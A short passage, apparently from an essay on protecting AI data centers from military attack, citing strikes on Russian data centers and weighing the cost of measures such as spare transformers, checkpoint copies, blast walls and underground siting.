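The case is much easier to make in Russia. Antoniuk reports that the country had 181 data centers in February 2026. In October, Ukraine wholly or partly disabled three Yandex sites, equal to 1.7% of that total, and large sites are presumably more likely targets than average ones. Attacks have also continued since the strike on VK, including on Federal Tax Service data centers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*.

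An owner can buy some protection for much less than 7% of a site's cost. Copies of checkpoints and a spare transformer cost well under 1% of a $10 billion site and would also help after an accident. The operator can delay installing nets and blast walls until the threat is greater, if it has already done the engineering and ordered the materials. Burying the site can't be postponed this way, because it means starting again somewhere else. Delay also carries a diplomatic risk, since hardening a site during a crisis may provoke a rival.
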